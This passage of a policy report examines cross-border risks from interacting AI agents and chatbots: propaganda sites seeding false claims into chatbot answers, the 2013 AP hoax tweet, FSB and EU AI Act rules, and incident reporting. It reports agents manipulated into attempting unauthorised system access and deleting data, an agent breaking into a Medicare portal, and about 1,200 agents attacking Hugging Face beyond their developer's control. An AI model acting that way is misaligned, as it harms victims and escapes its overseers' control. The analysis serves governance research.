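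A foreign government that runs fake accounts could issue valid credentials to its operators. If platforms stopped accepting that country's credentials, they would also silence its citizens.

### Shared detection and its errors

Platforms could also pool what they know, since each sees only its own part of a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of researchers, charities and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified reports. They want detectors to look for coordination between accounts, so that nobody has to judge which opinions are true. They also want regulators to require and audit this monitoring, because platforms earn money based on activity figures that fake accounts can inflate.

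Even an accurate detector could wrongly flag many genuine users. Suppose 1 per cent of a platform's 10 million accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine users. It would flag 90,000 fake accounts and 99,000 real ones. It would probably make these errors most often with people who coordinate for legitimate reasons, such as protesters who post the same slogan at an agreed time. Sharing the results between platforms would catch more of the swarm but could also get a wrongly flagged person banned from all of them.

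The consequences of an error therefore matter as much as its frequency. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional tools that label suspicious posts and let users hide them or move them down their feeds. A mistaken label does less harm than a mistaken ban, and an appeal could correct it. But if the tools learn from users' reports, a swarm could mass-report its opponents to get them labelled as bots. A government could also abuse the system by pressing platforms to treat its critics as a coordinated network.

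## False reports that spread from one automated system to another

A false report can spread without thousands of fake personas if it comes from an account that people already trust. On 23 April 2013 someone broke into the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. No AI agents took part, but the episode shows how false information can disrupt financial markets. False stories can now also pass through search engines and chatbots before anyone acts on them. Audits show that chatbots sometimes repeat such stories, though researchers disagree about how often and why. No one has reported serious harm from AI agents acting on those answers.

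### The false White House report of 2013

The message appeared at 1:07:50 p.m. New York time (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). The Dow Jones index fell 1 per cent in two minutes, from 14,697 to 14,554, and fully recovered by 1:18 (Shine, *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*). Reuters estimated that the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500 (KQED, 2013). Oil also fell, while gold, the dollar and US government bonds rose, so the effects reached markets that matter far outside the United States.

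Trading programs could already read news. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold feeds that scored the words in each article as good or bad for prices, and since 2009 one supplier had let trading firms put tweets into their programs. A sentence about explosions at the White House would have been scored as very bad for prices.

It is less clear that these programs started the selling. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* relays a *Wall Street Journal* account in which programs took the tweet at face value. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that the first high-frequency traders did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most programs respond to data within milliseconds. He thought people made the first trades and programs that follow the market then joined in. His timing argument seems the stronger evidence,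 although a program that waited for a second signal, such as a burst of retweets, might also have taken 15 seconds.

If Hunsader is right, a program could react to the false report without reading it, by selling when the report drove prices down. Better checks on news feeds would not have protected such a program. Prices recovered quickly because AP and the White House denied the story within minutes and traders believed them. A false report about a small foreign bank might take much longer to disprove.

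### From a website to an agent's decision

A false claim can now reach an AI agent in four steps:

1. An automated website publishes the claim, often in several languages.
2. A search engine adds the page to its index.
3. Someone asks a chatbot about the subject. Its software searches the web and passes the pages it finds to the language model, which writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval.
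4. Another agent takes the answer as fact and sells a share, cancels an order or publishes a summary, which a search engine can index in turn.

A claim can also enter a model through its training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found Russian propaganda in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for training. That does not show what any model learned from it. Retrieval is faster, since an article can shape an answer the day it is published. According to Mezha, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, blames live search for a rise in chatbots' errors. Chatbots that used to decline some questions now answer them from whatever the search returns.

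Copies of one story can look like independent confirmation. In February 2026 the website of a Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment reported that Ukraine's president had described the front as "catastrophic" in a call with Belgium's prime minister. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) traced how twenty websites and nine Telegram channels spread the story in languages including Romanian, Greek and Polish. No other Belgian or Ukrainian news organisation reported the call, which probably never happened. A chatbot that searched in several languages could have found a site that looked local in each language, with all of the sites repeating the same short article.

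Asking several chatbots does not solve the problem, because their errors can be correlated. When three chatbots each confirm a third of false claims, all three will confirm 1 in 27 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 3 if they all rely on the same page.

### The Pravda network

Those twenty websites belong to the Pravda network, which automatically translates and republishes material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. The French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about six million articles across 370 sites in 2025, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*. Only 286 of the sites were active in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

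Few people read the sites in one Moscow-based "news" network. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one English-language site has 955 visitors a month. Many researchers therefore think the network writes for machines, a tactic that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, named "LLM grooming". Other Russian propagandists had the same aim. Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a separate organisation under Western sanctions, proposed about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*. The plans do not show whether the effort succeeded.

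NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34 per cent repeated the false claim, 48 per cent debunked it and 18 per cent did neither.

About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article containing one, so at least 95 repeated a claim without linking to the network. Many of these may have come from the two chatbots, out of ten, that never cite sources. But Pravda sites copy their stories from other sources, so a chatbot could also have found the same falsehood outside the network.

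### Grooming or gaps in coverage

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute NewsGuard's conclusion. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, relied on obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as misinformation even though they flagged the claim as doubtful. NewsGuard did score claims repeated with a caution as misinformation.

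In April 2025, researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, but only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The Pravda citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none appeared in answers about widely reported subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

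Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they find no better source, and that ordinary users will rarely see this. Their test was small, entirely in English, and included only three questions on widely reported subjects. They accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does so, because it copies stories whether or not Western media have covered them.

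The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A network that publishes millions of articles on almost everything will fill many data voids without targeting them. An invented event also starts as a data void, since reputable news organisations don't cover it until they have a reason to deny it. A chatbot is therefore most vulnerable to a false report in its first hours, which is also when a trading agent has most to gain from acting on it.

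### What audits found in 2026

NewsGuard's January 2026 test found that chatbots repeated Pravda claims half the time, according to Pplware. That is up from a third, but the test used only five claims, so the increase could reflect the choice of claims as much as any change in the chatbots.

Whether a chatbot repeats a false report can depend on the language of the question. Journalists at France 24 asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in Ukraine. Pplware reports that Copilot correctly called the story false in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi tested six models on seven questions about the war and also found that the language of a question affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda. NewsGuard attributes the gap between languages partly to weaker fact-checking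 in smaller ones.

The British think tank Demos tested five companies' models in English, German and French on claims from a fake human rights group under EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of the answers treated the group's claims as legitimate or endorsed them, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked them. Another 31 per cent discussed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that only developers could use.

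The highest figures come from questions built around data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) analysed 128 answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and 128 from Mistral Large about contested or false claims.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

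Claude therefore presented a claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes. An agent that asked only once could not have detected this inconsistency.

At the low end, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda cited in only 2 of 30 queries. These results are compatible because the audits used different questions and counted different things. Together, they support Alyukov and colleagues on where chatbots fail, but make the failures seem harder to dismiss, particularly outside English.

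Estimates of how often ordinary users ask such questions are much less certain. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplies survey figures on chatbot use by population and by Ukraine's popularity in Google searches. The result is a rough guess because people may ask chatbots about different subjects from those they search for. An answer counted as Russian-influenced may also still debunk the claim.

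### Tracing, counting and waiting

Chatbots could pass on a record of where each claim came from, including the original publisher and the time. In the Belgian case, this record would have led an agent from twenty sites back to one radio station. In 2013 it would have made matters worse, because it would have confirmed that the tweet came from AP's genuine account. The record shows who published a claim, not whether it is true. It can also be incomplete. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so GDI's researchers had to look for the sources in the text of the answers.

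An agent could instead count sources by origin, treating all copies of a story as one. Claude came close to this with Volnoye, when it noted that every report it had found went back to the Russian defence ministry. In 2013, a rule requiring two independent origins would have stopped a program from selling on the tweet alone, since no other news organisation was reporting explosions, even though the building was full of journalists. It would not have stopped programs that reacted only to falling prices. The rule also holds back genuine scoops, which begin with one source. Copies can also be hard to recognise after translation and rewriting.

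Delaying automated action would give someone time to deny a false report. In 2013, a five-minute delay on trades based on unconfirmed news would probably have kept programs that read the tweet from trading on it before it was denied. It would not have delayed the people who, according to Hunsader, sold first, or the programs that followed them. Trading firms would also be reluctant to wait voluntarily, because when the news is true, those who act first make the most money. A delay is better suited to an agent that books travel or orders supplies. But a fixed delay does little against a claim as obscure as the one about Volnoye, which nobody may ever bother to deny. The agent would have to wait for confirmation of such claims, however long that took.

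Developers can also exclude known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites out of its training data. When GDI used a list of 191 sites to filter Claude's search results, the number of answers with those sites in their results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the test was too small to show any effect on whether the answers agreed with the claim. False stories can still get through on sites that are not excluded. After Copilot stopped citing Pravda sites in March 2025, it cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK, according to The Decoder. A list of propaganda sites also would not have helped in the 2013 case, because nobody would have included AP.

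### A publisher, a chatbot and a public in three countries

Pro-Russian sites claimed that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had tried to sell gold from the Amulsar mine to Turkish companies at a discount. Pplware reports that the story was false and that several chatbots told users it was true. If the publisher is in Crimea, the chatbot's provider is in France and the people misled are in Armenia, three sets of laws apply, and each covers a different part of the harm.

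The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, but it has no police or courts in Crimea that could take the sites down. Each member state decides whether to block access, and DFRLab found the network's articles still readily available in the EU. Blocking the sites in the EU would also not protect readers in Armenia.

The French provider did not invent the story and may never have dealt with the publisher. Centrum.cz reports that there is no direct legal liability for disinformation spread by AI, and that providers need only be transparent and reduce the risk. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) indicates that sanctions on a publisher do not reliably keep its material out of chatbots' answers.

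An Armenian court could hear a defamation claim from the prime minister, but defamation law protects his reputation and does little for voters who believed the story. To enforce a judgment, he would need authorities in Russia or France to cooperate. Armenian officials could also ask the provider to correct its chatbot's answer, but the article would stay online, where other chatbots could retrieve it.

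## International arrangements now in place

No single authority had jurisdiction over the publisher, the chatbot company and the misled readers in the Armenian case. Governments have begun to set up arrangements for cross-border AI risks, but none is designed mainly for interacting agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) gives financial firms advice that it cannot enforce. The EU AI Act binds companies that sell AI in Europe, wherever they are based. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, work on shared knowledge and records.

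### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, and consults about 70 more through regional groups. It studied the effects of AI on the financial system in 2017 and 2024. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's draft practices of June 2026 as the board's first attempt to turn that work into operational guidance.

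The draft contained 12 practices for the boards and senior managers of financial firms. Four cover how a firm governs its overall use of AI, and eight cover an AI system from first proposal to retirement. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a July presentation, describes them. A firm should keep an accurate record of where it uses AI, judge how important and risky each use is before it starts, and keep testing afterwards. It should also decide how people will supervise each system, include AI in its cyber exercises and monitor how much it depends on a few suppliers.

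The FSB published the final version on 15 October, with the same 12 headings but stronger advice on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. The old comparison could have misled managers, who can usually rely on a new employee to recognise an instruction's unstated limits.

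One case study in the final report concerns a large life insurer. During testing, people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The best argument for the practices is that the insurer found these problems before any customer was affected. A careful firm would want to adopt nearly all of the practices anyway.

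Firms are supposed to follow the practices all the time, so no particular event triggers them. The FSB cannot punish a firm that ignores them. Under its charter, its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. The practices encourage firms and supervisors to share information within and across countries, but a bank that finds a fault in an agent reports it, if at all, to its own regulator. In 2025 the FSB published FIRE, a common format for such reports. Each authority chooses whether to use the format, which would make incidents from several countries easier to compare.

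### How advice becomes a national rule

An international standard without legal force can become binding when countries write it into their own rules. The liquidity coverage ratio, which prepares banks for withdrawals, began as a standard from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors with no power to make law. The EU and the United States then adopted it as rules that banks' own regulators enforced. But a country that adopts a standard can still exempt a bank that later turns out to need it. American regulators applied the full requirement only to the largest banks, and Silicon Valley Bank was exempt when it failed in 2023.

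The AI practices are at an earlier stage. According to the FSB's June press release (FSB, 2026), they are not meant to establish an international standard or prescribe how firms should adopt AI. They can still affect a bank through its existing duties under national law, which would also be the source of any penalty. For example, national law may require "adequate" risk management. If the FSB and most large banks regard keeping a record of a bank's agents as normal, a bank without one will struggle to convince an examiner that its controls are adequate.

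Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects the practices to influence supervisors in this way, and advises financial firms to compare their own controls with them. The industry is wary of this possibility. GFMA, an association of large financial firms, asked the FSB in its *Response to Consultation* to keep its approach based on principles and not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. The request is partly self-interested, but the association has a point about case studies. A control that worked for one insurer's agents may be useless for another firm's, and an examiner working from a checklist may not notice the difference.

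National authorities have started to pass on the FSB's work. The Bank of Japan announced the final report to Japanese readers in *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*. Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, cites recent FSB work on cyber risk in *Frontier and agentic AI*, which it says creates no requirements. Britain's FCA went further in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It appeared less than six weeks after the FSB's final report, too soon to assume that the report prompted it.

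The FSB puts pressure on its members mainly by publishing comparisons of them, which can be embarrassing but do not always work. An FSB peer review in October 2026 found that few governments had credibly arranged emergency funding for large failing banks in advance, though they have all discussed the subject since the 2008 crisis. We should expect no faster progress on AI agents without a stronger incentive.

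### Bailey's warning to the G20

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. They received the letter ahead of a meeting in Asheville, North Carolina (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He wrote that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

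According to the press release summarising his letter (FSB, 2026), Bailey was mainly worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks. He thought the newest models might change the speed, scale and economics of these attacks enough to damage confidence across the financial system. He asked authorities to support the safe release and deployment of models worldwide, and financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack.

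The practices only partly address the risks raised in the letter. The FSB said in June that it did not develop them for the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* links the concern about those risks at the time partly to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. A bank that follows all 12 practices still has no say in when a developer releases a model that can break into its systems. Bailey's request to governments addresses that problem, but the FSB has no authority over developers. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* notes that many countries still lack rules for deploying advanced models.

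Bailey wrote to the G20 again before its October meeting in Bangkok, according to FSB (2026). The ministers then received the finalised practices and a note on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value.

### Interacting agents in the FSB's text

The FSB's draft warned that several agents "may interact in unanticipated ways", a passage Ramasamy quotes in *Response to Consultation*. Ramasamy argued that the subject deserved fuller treatment because firms already use chains of agents, each handling one stage of a task, and new risks can arise when one agent hands its work to the next. According to The Asian Banker, the draft also recognised that shared models, data and cloud providers could make firms behave alike and amplify herding. The final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), mentions "disruption to connected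 systems" and warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

The FSB addresses each firm separately, which limits what its remedies can do. Suppose a bank follows the new advice on approval triggers and requires a person to approve any transfer above £1 million. Fifty of its agents read the same warning about a foreign bank, and each withdraws £900,000. The bank has moved £45 million without anyone's approval. It could fix this by adding a trigger for the combined amount, since it can see all fifty transfers. But if the agents belong to fifty different banks, each bank sees only its own £900,000 transfer and has no reason to stop it.

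A central bank or supervisor would have to collect the data from all fifty banks. Under the practice on suppliers, firms should monitor concentration, which would help, but a bank knows only which model it uses itself, so it cannot tell from its own records how correlated its agents are with everyone else's.

### The EU's duties on the most advanced models

The EU AI Act is law, unlike the FSB's practices. It applies to a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if it is American or Chinese. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative within the EU.

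The strictest duties cover models with systemic risk, in the Act's sense of that term. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission can also add a model on its own initiative. Article 55 then requires the developer to do four things:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
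- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise from its development or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and where appropriate to national authorities;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

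This is much more power than Australia had after the Medicare break-in, but it covers only the EU market. If the Commission withdrew a model from sale, the developer could still run it in California, and agents there could reach European computers over the internet.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code addresses interaction between agents more directly than the Act does, listing a model's tendency to collude, miscoordinate or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have a reason to test for these problems, but Article 55 does not require two developers to test their agents together. Each could test its own model thoroughly with stand-ins for other developers' models and still miss problems that arise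 when the actual models interact.

### Article 73 and the dates that moved

Article 73 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, not to models. These include systems that help control electricity supplies or decide who gets credit. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the EU country where it happened. The Act counts four kinds of harm as serious: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

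The deadlines depend on the harm, and the code of practice sets similar deadlines for reports under Article 55. The table gives the deadline for a first report, counted from when the company learns of the event or, under the code, learns that its model was involved.

| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Most advanced models, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
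| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later. This is sensible, since OpenAI said one reason it didn't warn Australia sooner was that it wanted to understand the facts. A provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could destroy evidence.

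Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026, *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for credit or electricity, now have until 2 December 2027. Those built into certain products that already need safety checks under other EU laws have until 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little use before those dates. The amendments did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing Article 55, so as of December 2026 the EU can enforce its reporting rule for the most advanced models.

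Many of the agents discussed earlier would fall outside Article 73 even after 2027, because the Act does not list share trading, moving savings between banks or posting on social media as high-risk uses. Some financial firms will also have less to report, because Article 73 narrows a provider's duty if another EU law already requires equivalent reports, as DORA may.

### Does Article 73 assume a single faulty system?

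Critics say that Article 73 was written for one faulty system and overlooks harm that several systems cause together. The wording gives them some support because it refers to an AI system in the singular. Article 3 defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of the listed harms. Article 73 requires a report once the provider finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between "the AI system" and the incident.

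The text is wider than the criticism suggests. An "incident" need not be a malfunction, so a system that worked as designed can still be involved in one. The system can lead to the harm "directly or indirectly" and need not be the only cause. If two companies' agents, both high-risk systems, together disrupted a power station, both providers would have to report it. A court would be unlikely to excuse them just because the definition uses the word "an".

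The criticism is stronger when applied to how a provider decides whether there was a causal link. Suppose 12 companies' agents control car charging, and each company's agents add 0.3 gigawatts of demand at the same moment. The total is 3.6 gigawatts, more than the 3 gigawatts that Europe's reserve can cover, and some customers lose power. Each company asks whether its own agents caused this. Without them, demand would still have jumped by 3.3 gigawatts and exceeded the reserve. All twelve can therefore say, truthfully, that the failure would have happened anyway. Lawyers have ways to deal with causes of this kind, but an engineer filling in a form within two days may not think of them. (Home charging agents would probably not be high-risk in the first place.)

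Article 73 also leaves each provider to investigate its own system. National authorities must pass every report to the Commission immediately, so the Commission could notice when several reports describe the same event. Article 74 lets the Commission and national authorities propose joint investigations into high-risk systems that present a serious risk in more than one country. Authorities can therefore connect the reports, but only if companies file them. A better rule might require a report whenever a system took part in a serious incident and leave the authorities to determine the cause.

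### Which incidents should other governments hear about?

A reporting rule protects another country only if the report reaches it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September. If the code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, but to the AI Office in Brussels. Neither Article 55 nor the code requires a developer to warn a victim in Australia. Article 73 reports go to authorities in the EU country where the incident happened, and this one happened outside the EU.

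It is also doubtful that the EU rules would have applied. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and the agent ran on an experimental model. Article 55, however, covers systemic risks from a model's development. The two provisions are compatible if the developer later sells the model, but the Act does not seem to cover an experimental model that is never sold. The same uncertainty would apply to the Hugging Face attack, where most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

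Under a threshold based on damage, neither incident would have been reported to other governments, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and the agents took limited data. Yet other governments had reason to care about the Hugging Face attack before any damage was known. The agents had left their developer's control, they had reached a supplier that developers in many countries rely on, and nobody could say which other systems they had entered. Any government could have used that information to check its own networks.

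It makes sense to set a lower threshold for an alert than for a joint response. An alert could be a few lines naming the affected service and explaining how the agents got in, and an unnecessary one would waste only a few hours of someone's time. Asking several countries to disconnect a service is far more disruptive and should require evidence of serious harm or of a spread that one country cannot stop. By this standard, the Hugging Face attack would have justified an alert to other governments but not a coordinated shutdown. The Medicare break-in by itself would have justified a prompt warning to Australia and little more.

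Low thresholds can produce so many notices that officials miss an important one. A standard form with a field for whether the agents are still active would help them sort the notices.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The EU's rules give governments little help if an agent from an American company disrupts a Chinese system, or the reverse. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced an arrangement that might help in such cases.

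The American and Chinese accounts of their AI talks differ in emphasis. On 25 September the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington said both sides had agreed to that name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*.

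The two sides' different names for the talks could affect what they cover. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, so officials who took the American title literally might leave out a cascade among cheap trading agents, which the Chinese title would easily cover. Whatever they call the talks, both sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident for the channel to be useful in an emergency.

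An arrangement between two governments does not by itself require a company to tell either government anything. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so American officials could not have warned Beijing before then. Either government might hesitate to send a warning, because an accurate account of what an agent did would reveal what the country's best models can do and where its defences failed.

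The September statements do not show whether the planned exchange took place or whether the channel works. Past experience is a reason for caution. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined, although the two countries had a line for such calls. A successful drill, in which officials on each side received a test alert and passed it to a company that could stop an agent, would be better evidence than any announcement.

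### The United Nations and the OECD

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers, which the founding resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

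Neither body can compel a company to hand over records or order anyone to stop an agent. The resolution also limits both to non-military uses. The panel could still improve understanding of the risks from interacting agents if it gathered the scattered evidence and judged how strong it is, since most countries have no institute that can do this. An annual report is far too slow for an emergency, but it could help governments agree on what they are worried about.

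The OECD has done more on incidents. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident covers harm that results directly or indirectly from "one or more AI systems". This wording resolves the question critics raise about Article 73 of the EU AI Act, because a report can describe a harm that several systems caused together without attributing it to one of them. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework of 29 items, seven of them mandatory. If national regulators used it, they could compare a report from Australia with one from France.

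The OECD receives no compulsory incident reports, and its public monitor instead collects incidents from news coverage. This works for events that journalists notice, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but it is a poor way to detect trouble among agents. A monitor that depends on the news could not have recorded the Medicare break-in until about three months after it happened. The OECD's records also cannot show how often agents interfere with one another if each company involved sees only its own side of the event and never describes it to anyone.

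## Whether national regulation is enough

Whether countries can deal with these risks separately depends on how the harm spreads and who can stop it. The table compares nine cases.

| Case | What interacted | AI agents? | How harm spread or could spread | Border that mattered | Who could stop it | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Trading programs | No | Feedback loop in futures, then arbitrage into shares | None during the crash | The Chicago exchange, for futures | A five-second pause |
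| German solar inverters, until the retrofit | Inverters with one cut-off frequency | No | Simultaneous disconnection could have caused power cuts | Germany and the rest of the continental grid | Germany, for its own inverters | Varied settings |
| False White House report, 2013 | A hacked news account, people and trading programs | No | From American shares to oil, gold and the dollar | Markets abroad that follow American prices | AP and the White House | A denial within minutes |
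| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Depositors with phones and computers | No | Each withdrawal encouraged others | Mostly none | American authorities | Closure, then emergency loans to other banks |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Generators and their protection systems | No | Rising voltage and a cascade | Spain and Portugal | Grid operators, with better voltage control | Disconnection from France limited the spread |
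| Amazon outage, 2025 | Two copies of an update program | No | Cascade through dependent services | Foreign customers and systems in Virginia | Amazon | Manual repair and limits on new work |
| Pravda stories in chatbots | Automated websites, search engines and chatbots | No, mostly chatbots | Copies of one story looked like confirmation | Publisher, chatbot company and readers in different countries | Chatbot companies, in part | Filtering, incompletely |
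| Medicare portal, 2026 | One agent and a website | Yes | It did not spread | American developer, Australian victim | OpenAI; Australia could only close the portal | Closing the portal |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | About 1,200 agents | Yes | Altered code could have reached other developers | Hugging Face's users abroad | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Locking the agents out and ending the tests |

Only the last two cases involved AI agents, all of them OpenAI's. In most cases in the table, a single organisation or government applied the remedy, which suggests that not every such problem needs an international answer.

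### The argument for acting together

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, puts the case for international action in Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*. It says that the cross-border risks of agents require "more than national regulation". Spelled out, an argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Harm from interacting agents crosses borders.
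2. The country that suffers the harm often cannot control its source.
3. The country that can control the source bears only part of the harm, and so does too little.
4. Joint action is feasible at an acceptable cost.

The first three premises would show that national regulation leaves a gap. Without the fourth, the gap might not be worth trying to close.

The best support for the first premise comes from power grids, since the Iberian cascade blacked out Portugal as well as Spain. The evidence from AI agents is weaker because the Medicare break-in had a foreign cause but did harm in only one country, and the Hugging Face attack mainly affected one American company.

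The claim that agents will regularly spread harm between countries is a forecast. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which sets out Partnership on AI's reasoning, bases it on the fact that many agents act online. An agent that writes code, for example, could leave a weakness in a program that people use abroad. The International Monetary Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) gives a more specific reason for finance: banks share software and suppliers, so attackers who find one weakness may be able to use it against many banks at once. Poorer countries with weaker defences may suffer most.

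### Who controls the source

The second premise holds for Amazon's outage and for Medicare. It also held when xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, some of them minors, in December 2025. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain and France investigated, and xAI then blocked such images in places where they were illegal. A government could get the tool blocked for users in its own country, but it could not stop someone in a more permissive country from making an image of one of its citizens. Grok was a single chatbot, but each government's reach would be limited in the same way with interacting agents.

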